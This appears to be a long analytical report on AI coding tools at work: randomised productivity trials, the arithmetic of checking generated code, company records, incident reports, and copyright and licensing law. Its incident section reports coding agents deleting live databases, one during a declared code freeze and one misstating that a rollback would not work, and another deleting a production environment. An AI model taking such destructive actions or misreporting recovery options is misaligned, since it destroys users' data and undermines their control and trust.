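The Next Web wrote that AI "ships a security hole" in nearly half of its code, which overstates Veracode's result. Veracode describes its tasks as security tasks, and a function that formats a date would give a model far fewer chances to create a flaw. The 44% therefore applies to security-related work, not to everything a team writes. A failure rate for human developers on the same tasks would also help put the figure in context. Veracode profits when companies worry about generated code, so an independent replication would be valuable.

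### Felt speed and measured speed

A tool that makes mistakes can still save time if the mistakes are quick to fix. Randomised trials test this by assigning access to AI at random, either by person or by task.

In the best-known trial, run by METR from February to June 2025 (Becker and colleagues), experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* lists possible causes of the slowdown, including that the developers accepted less than 44% of the generated code and spent 9% of their time cleaning it up.

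The tools in that trial are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters, because if experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up at all, their estimates of how much it does deserve little weight.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

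METR calls the new data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI would have helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Developers who started an agent and did something else while it worked found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

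METR is now trying other designs. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares two models and does not measure the effect of using AI. The job also suits AI well because timing the script shows whether it has become faster, and few tasks in a company are as easy to check.

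Trials inside companies have produced more favourable results. *One Developer Is All You Need* cites a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm that found an average productivity gain of 26%. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code base well gained little or nothing. This agrees with METR's first trial, whose participants were experienced developers working on projects they knew.

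Productivity also has no agreed measure. In their systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study uses five of them. One trial may time tasks while another counts finished pieces of work, and both will report the result as "productivity". Wittig and Mailach conclude that coding assistants can help but that the evidence does not support any simple claim about all settings.

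### What checking costs

A simple calculation shows how errors and checking time combine. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With a tool, the developer spends 5 minutes writing the instructions and 20 minutes checking the result. If the result is wrong, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand after all. The expected time is then:

prompting + checking + (failure rate × time by hand)

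At a failure rate of 51%, the highest consistent with Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode 2.0, the expected time is 5 + 20 + 0.51 × 60, or about 56 minutes, so the tool saves about four minutes. It stops saving time when the failure rate rises above about 58%, because failed attempts then waste more time than successful ones save.

The picture changes quickly when checking takes more or less time:

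| Checking time | Expected time at 51% failures | Failure rate at which the tool stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 41 minutes | 83% |
| 10 minutes | 46 minutes | 75% |
| 20 minutes | 56 minutes | 58% |
| 30 minutes | 66 minutes | 42% |
| 45 minutes | 81 minutes | 17% |

In this example, cutting the checking time from 20 minutes to 10 saves as much time as cutting the failure rate from 51% to 34%. Better tests or, for some code, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) can therefore save as much time as a considerably better model. This may be why so many Stack Overflow respondents say their trust depends on how easily they can check the code.

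The time the task takes by hand matters too. With the same 25 minutes of prompting and checking, a senior developer who could do the job by hand in 30 minutes saves time on average only if the tool fails less than 17% of the time. A junior developer who would need two hours still saves time at a failure rate of 79%. This may partly explain why juniors gained most in the company trial, though they may also take longer to check the code and miss more mistakes.

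The expected time of 41 minutes in the first row of the table holds only if a five-minute check is enough to catch the failures. If a quick check misses half of them, and each missed failure takes four hours to find and repair later, the expected time rises to about 87 minutes. With a careful 20-minute check that misses one failure in ten, it is about 65 minutes, which is still slower than working by hand.

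Other assumptions in the example are too pessimistic. Developers rarely throw away all of a failed attempt. If they can repair it in 20 minutes, the expected time drops to about 35 minutes. They can also ask the tool to try again, although a task it has already failed is probably harder than average. And developers lose no time while an agent works if they have something else to do.

The calculation also leaves out the reviewer's time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined the records of 718 firms and found that review times rose after they adopted coding agents.

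### How far the tests resemble a company's own code

Most of these benchmarks use open-source projects, and models are trained on a lot of open-source code. Their training data includes little of any company's internal code, and practitioners described this barrier to Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues. Benchmark scores therefore probably overstate how well a tool will do on the same kind of task inside a company. The tasks can also be small. In METR's study of maintainers, the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, while a new feature in a business system may need hundreds.

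Other differences make the tools look worse than they would in practice. The maintainers in METR's study judged a single attempt, whereas a developer in a company can answer the agent's questions, point out a mistake and let it continue. OpenAI notes that the problem descriptions in such benchmarks came out of long discussions, so a description alone may leave out things the participants knew. The projects in FrontierCode are well known and have demanding maintainers. A script that adds up one department's travel expenses does not have to meet their standard, though software that moves a bank's money may have to meet a stricter one.

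The participants in METR's speed trials had a median of ten years' experience, worked on their own projects and chose which tasks to submit. Employees have less choice of tasks, and many know the code less well. The trial at Microsoft, Accenture and the third firm is closer to ordinary company work, but its average combines juniors who gained a lot with seniors who gained almost nothing, so it is a poor predictor for a team made up mostly of one group.

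Veracode's figures describe code as a model writes it. In most companies, a reviewer, and often a security scanner, checks the code before release. Some flaws will still reach customers, and only records of live use can show how many.

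## Company records and incident reports from live use

Records from live use show that AI tools greatly increase the amount of code developers produce. In one large study, developers did not later undo a larger share of changes. In another, the increase in work that reached users was much smaller than the increase in code written. Incident reports describe cases in which a coding agent deleted live data or an AI tool's advice contributed to an outage.

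### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

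A simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of everything else that changed in that time, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while colleagues without it go from 20 to 22, her output has grown by 50% and theirs by 10%. The estimated gain from AI is then about 36% (1.5 divided by 1.1).

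Measured this way, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for AI users and non-users alike. He and colleagues couldn't tell from the data whether better models, AI review bots or something unrelated to AI caused that rise, so they estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

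Even the lower figure is uncertain. When the researchers used two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, the average gain shrank to between 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but developers chose how much to use the tools, and more productive people may use AI more.

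Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down experienced developers working on mature projects. Companies whose most important systems are old may therefore gain less.

The company was also close to an ideal customer for these tools. It set no limit on AI spending, and its monthly bill per developer for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

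### What a revert shows

Developers can revert a change, meaning undo it, if it causes a problem such as charging customers the wrong amount. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as AI use spread, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

However, the number of failures can grow even when their share stays flat. Reverts per developer rose by about 40% while all pull requests rose by 80%, so reverts made up a smaller part of the total. The developer-level figure counts reverts by who opens them, so if a colleague undoes a developer's faulty code, the revert appears in the colleague's record.

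Many faults never lead to a revert. The shop's team might keep the discount feature and correct the calculation in a new pull request, or not notice the mistake for months. The code might also work but be so tangled that the next developer needs twice as long to change it.

He and colleagues looked for the first kind of fault by checking what developers did in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. Over the whole period, though, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests in general. The researchers had no bug-tracking records, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

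Bugs can also go unnoticed for much longer than two weeks. Outlook failed for most of a day in November 2026 because of a faulty fix that Microsoft had released in July, according to the newsletter *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), which relays Microsoft's initial report. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved in the outage, but an error in generated code could go unnoticed for just as long.

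Churn, the amount of code that developers later rewrite or delete, captures some of what reverts miss. Popescu and colleagues, in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), compared code by agents and by people in open-source projects and found more churn in the agents' contributions. Churn is an imperfect sign of poor quality, since even well-written prototypes change a lot and teams may use agents to write them. Other evidence is mixed. Some of the company study's researchers had earlier found that projects adopting Cursor sped up in the short term but became more complex over time. A controlled experiment they cite found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI help.

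### Reviewers with twice the work

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the way they handled them changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
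| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company kept pace mostly by letting work skip human review. When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

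The flat revert share has two possible explanations. The lost human comments may rarely have caught the kind of fault that leads to a revert, in which case the company gave up little. Or they may have caught faults that take longer to surface and will cause problems later. Reviewers also learn the code base by reading it, and the study did not measure how much of that learning was lost.

### More code, few more releases

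In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They combined public GitHub activity with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot.

The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. However, this method counts anything else that raised activity between the two years as an effect of AI. To test for this, the study ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found only very small effects.

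The further a measure lies from writing code, the less it grew. These are the estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits thus became a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. This elasticity measures how well one input can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

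If human effort stays the same and the earlier stage produces A times as much, the output of the next stage grows by this factor:

(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the earlier one. At θ = 0.5, for example, 1% more code raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%, doubling the code raises it by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. A company that has already doubled its code would therefore gain little from more unless it also frees up people to review and release it.

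The percentages are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so developers who write little code count as much as those who write a lot. In an example from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only about 11%.

The release figure also covers far fewer developers than the commit figure, because the method leaves out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. For GitHub's own agent, the commit estimate is based on 57,377 developers and the release estimate on 7,335.

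The study also covers mainly public repositories and leaves out software that companies write for internal use. In the study, a release is a numbered, packaged version, which a company that updates its website several times a day may never publish. The developers adopted the agents during 2025, so the results may understate what newer agents can do. Still, the pattern matches the company study, where human review was the stage that could not keep up.

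Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The data are consistent with either explanation.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says it had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent's output also wrongly stated that a rollback to an earlier version would not work, and that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

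Nobody disputed that the agent had deleted the data. SaaStr said the biggest problem was the shared database, which meant the agent was working directly on customers' data while it developed the app, and partly blamed itself for not realising this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The Stack thought the incident was overblown because Replit had backups that could restore the whole project with one click.

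Replit then separated the two databases automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses its own live database while the editor keeps using the development one.

In a similar case in April 2026, an agent in Cursor running the model Claude Opus deleted the live data of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, and three months of customer records disappeared. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and the model, among others. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that many people online blamed Crane. According to Crane, the agent used an access key that the company had created for routine work on web domains, and the company did not know the key could also delete stored data.

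Railway, the hosting company, recovered the data. Its web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases, Tom's Hardware reported.

Both changes would have protected the data however inaccurate the agent was, by limiting what it could reach or making its mistakes reversible. An agent with permission to delete a database can do far more harm with one mistake than an assistant that suggests the same command to a developer.

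### Two disputes at Amazon

Amazon, which builds and uses AI coding tools, disagreed with the press about what caused two sets of outages. The first was in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers used was then down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report.

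Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service that customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

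The employees' and Amazon's accounts are mostly compatible. Employees blamed Kiro's choice to delete the environment, while Amazon blamed the permissions that let it do so. Amazon does not directly deny that Kiro made that choice, and the outage required both the choice and the permissions. The accounts contradict each other on one point, since employees spoke of a second outage involving AI and Amazon calls the claim of a second event at AWS entirely false.

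Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents as well as people.

The second dispute concerned Amazon's shop. In March 2026, its website had several serious outages within a week, one of which blocked checkout and account access for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and mentioned new uses of generative AI that did not yet have established safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the reference to AI was gone from the document before the meeting.

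Amazon says only one of these incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting one team's error spread so widely. It updated its internal guidance, and denies reports that it requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

By Amazon's own account, inaccurate output contributed to an outage. The problem was the information the tool had, which is the context problem that practitioners described in the interviews. A count of only faulty generated code would miss this incident.

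AI can also contribute to an outage without writing code or giving advice on it. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several American banks and the National Security Agency had outages in November 2026, which Senator Mark Warner's office linked to badly implemented security patches. The patches repaired flaws that AI models had found faster than staff could safely fix them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff on this work.

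### Why these records give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of AI-assisted changes that caused harm and the total number of AI-assisted changes. Incident reports provide part of the count of harmful changes. The company study provides much of the total for one company, but it has no incident records.

Both kinds of source are also selective. A company that reaches its target has more reason to open its records to researchers than one whose experiment failed, even if it leaves the analysis to them, as this company did. Journalists choose dramatic cases, such as the loss of a database in nine seconds, over uneventful releases. Many outages become public only because a founder complains on social media or an employee leaks a document, so if a bank quietly restores a backup, the incident will not appear in the news.

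Researchers have begun to collect incidents more systematically. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving all kinds of AI agents, and separates events that caused real harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, 67 of which involve coding agents. Only 72 of the 199 harmed anyone in live use, most often through data loss (32 cases).

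In that catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This may reflect wider use more than greater danger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months. If agent use elsewhere grew half as fast, a sixfold rise in reported incidents would mean each task had become safer. Journalists and researchers may also be looking harder for such incidents than they were a year ago.

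*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) notes that public reports also tend to omit the user's instructions to the agent, for privacy and other reasons. Without them, outsiders often can't tell whether the agent ignored its instructions or followed careless ones.

### Where the records and the developers disagree

Developers' complaints about code review match the company records well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects practitioners' posts, including one titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" Review queues did get longer at the company in the study, but its developers also produced more, contrary to the first half of the title.

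The records agree less well with what developers say about trust, which for many depends on being able to check the output easily. At the company studied, people commented on a smaller share of the code as AI wrote more of it. Developers may have checked their own changes carefully before anyone else saw them, which the records would not show. Still, developers who value checking may do less of it when the review queue gets long.

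Estimates of speed also differ. Many users in the survey by Giray and colleagues thought AI halved the time a task took, which would double their output on such tasks. The gain attributed to AI is about 50% in the company's records and far smaller in the GitHub data by the time software is released. A developer may therefore be right that AI halves the time a task takes but wrong to expect the product in half the time.

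The revert figures seem to conflict with surveys, such as the DORA research programme's, that link AI use to less stable releases. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo in which 81% of 300 engineering leaders at large companies reported an outage or other live incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo sells debugging tools, so it profits from concern about bugs, and the leaders decided for themselves what counted as linked to AI.

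Both findings can still be true. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month and has one AI-linked outage in six months. Its engineering leader would truthfully answer yes, although only one change in 60,000 caused an outage, too few to noticeably change the revert share. The leader of a company with such an outage every week would also answer yes.

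## Copyright and licences: the law and what developers believe

A company that uses generated code may infringe someone else's copyright or break an open-source licence, which sets the terms for reusing published code. Even if nothing in the code was copied, it may belong to nobody, because a machine wrote it. Courts have settled only parts of these issues, and suppliers' contracts leave much of the remaining risk with the customer.

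### How someone else's function gets into a product

The best-known example comes from the video game Quake III Arena, whose source code id Software published in 2005 under the GNU General Public License (GPL). One of its functions quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number, which games need to calculate lighting. In July 2021, days after the Copilot preview opened, the programmer Armin Ronacher showed Copilot reproducing this function almost word for word, including the original comments, and then suggesting the wrong licence for the code.

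This could happen because a model can memorise a passage that appears often enough in its training code, and many projects contain copies of the Quake function. In *DevLicOps*, a guide to licensing risk for IT managers, Sharma, Wright and colleagues (2025) list factors that make verbatim copying more likely, including larger models, duplicates in the training data and longer prompts.

Reproducing a passage of code does not automatically infringe copyright. Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote something, but not the idea behind it. Anyone may use the mathematical trick in the Quake function, for example, but its exact text and comments may be protected. A few lines that nobody could sensibly write differently are probably not protected, and the risk of infringement grows with the length and complexity of the passage.

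When an AI tool reproduces public code, it usually leaves out the author's name and licence. Most open-source licences allow copying only if the copy keeps the copyright notice, but the developer doesn't know that there was a notice to keep. If the licence is permissive, such as the MIT licence, the company can usually fix this by adding the notice. Some public code has no licence at all, and Parolini (2025) explains in *Legal Matters in Research Software* that nobody may reuse it. A 2020 analysis that Parolini cites found no licence in almost half of the most popular projects on GitHub.

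The GPL is a copyleft licence with stricter conditions. If a company sold a photo editor containing the Quake function, it would have to offer its customers the source code of the whole program under the GPL, and they could then pass it on. An online shop that runs the function only on its own servers does not distribute it, so it has no such obligation. The AGPL, a stricter variant, extends this requirement to modified software that people use over a network.

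A company that discovers such a function will normally remove it and write a replacement, but may still owe damages for copies already sold. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecommunications company Orange to pay more than €900,000 for violating the GPL, according to Sharma and colleagues. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that ignoring copyleft terms can be expensive in Europe, however the code got into the product. Sharma and colleagues also describe a US lawsuit that seeks to make the television maker Vizio publish its source code.

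### How often models copy

Close copies seem to be uncommon. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) cites a test by Xu and colleagues in which 0.88% to 2.01% of the code that leading models wrote was strikingly similar to existing open-source code, and the models often gave no licence information for it. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The test asked for functions that open-source projects already contained, so code for a company's own business rules should match less often.

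At these rates, 500 developers who each merge 40 changes a month, with one generated function in each change, would produce between about 180 and 400 matches a month. Many would be harmless, but someone would have to check them to find out which.

Sharma and colleagues cite a far higher figure, copying rates of up to 80% for some assistants, but don't say how the researchers obtained it. Tests of memorisation often give a model the beginning of a known file and check whether it can finish it, which is a poor guide to ordinary work. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) notes that earlier studies of memorised code relied on GPT-2 models, which are now obsolete.

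### What courts have decided about copied code

The main case about coding tools began in November 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They alleged that Copilot could reproduce their published code without the attribution that their licences require, and gave examples they called "essentially verbatim". By 2026 three claims were left, two for breach of contract and one under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information" such as an author's name or licence terms.

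On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the programmers' DMCA claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). It held that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the author's name, rather than removing the name from an existing copy. The court refused to consider the programmers' theory about the code used in training because they had not raised it properly in time. It did accept that they faced a substantial enough risk of harm to be allowed to sue.

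The court did not decide whether training on public code is lawful, although the headline of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) says the court "saves AI training". CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief on GitHub's side. Its article acknowledges that generated code can still lead to copyright liability, and that similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice. Mullin's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026) makes the narrower and more defensible argument that the programmers were stretching a limited provision into a new source of liability. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also opposed the claim.

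The two contract claims were not part of the appeal and remain with the trial court. In one, the plaintiffs accuse all the defendants of breaking open-source licences, and in the other they accuse GitHub of selling licensed material. These claims could matter more to software companies than the DMCA claim because they concern the licences themselves. None of the three claims is for ordinary copyright infringement or against a customer who used Copilot.

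Whether suppliers may train on copyrighted work without permission is a separate dispute, and US courts have not agreed. The question is whether the training counts as fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that a California judge found it fair for Meta to train on authors' books, and that the authors wanted to appeal because other rulings differed. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that had trained its system on material from the Westlaw database. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full court to reconsider.

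Sharma and colleagues point out that fair use may protect the company that trains a model but not a customer that ships output matching somebody else's code.

In Europe, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them in answer to simple prompts. It held OpenAI responsible for those answers, rather than the people who typed the prompts. The ruling may not protect companies that use generated code in the same way, because song lyrics are more clearly creative than most functions, and a company that sells a program containing copied code does more than type a prompt.

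No court has yet decided whether a company is liable for selling code that a tool copied without the company's knowledge. Existing US law suggests that it could be, because ignorance is not a defence to copyright infringement, although it can reduce the damages. Courts have also not decided how long a generated function must be, or how closely it must follow the original, before a licence such as the GPL applies to it.

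### Who owns code that a machine wrote

The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that copyright protects only what a human author contributes, and that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. People can own the parts they write themselves, their creative changes to generated material, and the way they select and arrange it. The Office judges this case by case, and anyone who registers a program must disclose generated parts that are more than trivial.

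A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had applied to register an image with his machine as its only author. The court therefore did not have to decide how much a person must add to a machine's work, which software companies need to know.

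European law is much the same. Parolini explains that under the EU's directive on computer programs, a program has copyright if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", and only a natural person can be an author. When a tool helps to write the code, somebody must be able to show a human contribution.

A developer who asks an AI tool for a function that checks postcodes and accepts the first answer probably has no copyright in that code, and neither does her employer. If she designs the program's structure and rewrites half of the function, copyright protects her own contributions. The company's copyright claim gets weaker as it hands more work to agents, because a feature that an agent planned, wrote and tested may contain very little that a person created.

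Suppliers' terms do not close this gap, although they seem to. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 terms-of-service and related documents from nine suppliers of coding tools. Under OpenAI's terms, users own the output and receive all of OpenAI's rights in it, "if any". Anthropic's consumer terms use the same two words. A supplier can only pass on rights it has, and if no human wrote the code, there may be none.

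How much copyright protection matters depends on who can see the code. Trade-secret law protects confidential information without registration until it becomes public, and it doesn't require a human author. That may be enough for a company whose software stays on its own servers, but it does little for code that runs in customers' browsers, where competitors can read it. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets.

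### What 574 developers think

*Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of developers and follow-up interviews with seven respondents. The team, which included a law researcher, emailed 30,659 people who had followed, copied or contributed to 30 GitHub projects related to AI code generation. The survey was open for six weeks from 21 January 2024 and received 574 valid responses from 73 countries, with 31% of respondents in the United States.

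Fewer than 2% of the people emailed gave a valid response, and the respondents had all shown an interest in AI coding tools, so the sample is likely to be friendlier to the tools than developers in general. The answers also predate most of the rulings above and the spread of coding agents.

One question was about who owns the copyright in generated code. The 554 respondents, all familiar with the tools, could choose more than one answer.

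| Owner of generated code | Respondents | US law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 242 (44%) | Probably right where no person shaped the code |
| The developer who wrote the prompt, or the employer | 201 (36%) | Right for human contributions, but a prompt alone is not enough |
| The authors of the training code | 156 (28%) | They keep their rights in passages that the tool copies, but gain none in the rest |
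| The makers of the model | 49 (9%) | No support, and suppliers' terms usually pass any rights to the user |
| Don't know or no opinion | 57 (10%) | Courts have left much of the question open |

Three-quarters of respondents were confident or very confident in their answers, although courts had not settled the matter. Stalnaker and colleagues were interested in what developers thought the answer should be, so a respondent who disagrees with the law is not necessarily mistaken about it.

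Some of the respondents' intuitions about ownership differ from the law. One compared the tool to a carpenter's computer-controlled machine and argued that the finished product belongs to the carpenter. The Copyright Office would answer that such a machine cuts exactly the shape the carpenter designed, while a model determines how the code is written. Other respondents based their claim on their work correcting and testing a rough draft, which is much closer to the Office's position. One said they used only tools whose terms gave the copyright to the customer, but those terms have little effect if the code isn't protected by copyright.

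Many respondents' views on copied code were closer to the law. They thought that basic functions should be free for everyone, because there are only so many ways to write them, and that copying becomes a problem when it involves large amounts of code. One went further and argued that licensing a single piece of code makes no sense. That is wrong for a substantial original passage, which stays under its project's licence when copied. Another saw no need to document generated code because they had used nothing that "cannot be googled anyway", but public code is not free to reuse just because anyone can read it.

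These beliefs seldom kept people from using the tools. Of the 57 respondents who knew the tools but had not made them part of their work, eight gave legal risk as a reason. Only 32 respondents said their organisation prohibited AI for coding, and ten of them thought legal worries had led to the ban. This fits the earlier surveys, in which few developers raised compliance unprompted.

Only 68 of the 574 respondents (12%) had formal training in copyright law or the legal side of generating code. Of these, 28 had sought it out themselves, 16 had received it from their employer, and 24 had done both. Employers had therefore trained 40 people, or 7% of all respondents, although Sharma and colleagues count only the 16. Even 40 may be too high, because some people took the question to mean training in AI generally.

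Developers without training often assume that somebody else is dealing with licensing. One interviewee said the legal department had approved the tools, so licensing was "kind of their problem". Relying on the lawyers is reasonable if they can see what the tools produce, but of the 445 respondents whose organisations allowed AI at least in part, only 83 (19%) knew of any process for documenting its use.

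The same interviewee thought it might be safer not to track which lines a model wrote. Lawyers at a previous job had advised against reading patents for a similar reason, since knowing about a patent can make an infringement deliberate and triple the damages. Deliberate infringement can also lead to higher damages under US copyright law. But a company that keeps no records can still be liable, and it will find it harder to prove which parts its own people wrote.

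### Filters, scanners and labels

The earliest safeguard is a match filter, which compares each suggestion with an index of public code and blocks the suggestion if a long enough stretch matches. GitHub's filter compares about 150 characters, including the code around the suggestion. GitHub can instead show the matching project and its licence, so that the developer can add a missing notice.

A filter should catch the Quake function if the tool reproduces it word for word. If the model renames the variables and rearranges a few lines, the text may no longer match, although a court could still consider it a copy. Sharma and colleagues report that filters are easy to get around, and warn that filters may make suggestions more generic.

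Licence scanners such as FOSSA, SCANOSS and Black Duck work later, on the code itself. They compare it with databases of open-source projects and report the matching lines, the licence and the share copied. Sharma and colleagues recommend scanning whenever a developer sends code to the shared repository. This is the first point at which the company can check all the code, because developers may use several assistants, some unapproved, and paste code from a browser.

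The right response to a match depends on the licence. Under a permissive one, the developer may only need to add the author's notice. If the code matches GPL code, Sharma and colleagues advise rewriting the function from scratch, and warn that changing a few lines to pass the scan is unlikely to be enough. They also recommend having trained people audit flagged code, which they rate as costly to set up and maintain. Scanners can also miss copied closed-source code. An interviewee in the survey by Stalnaker and colleagues, who checked generated code by searching for it online, pointed out that nobody can search closed-source code that way.

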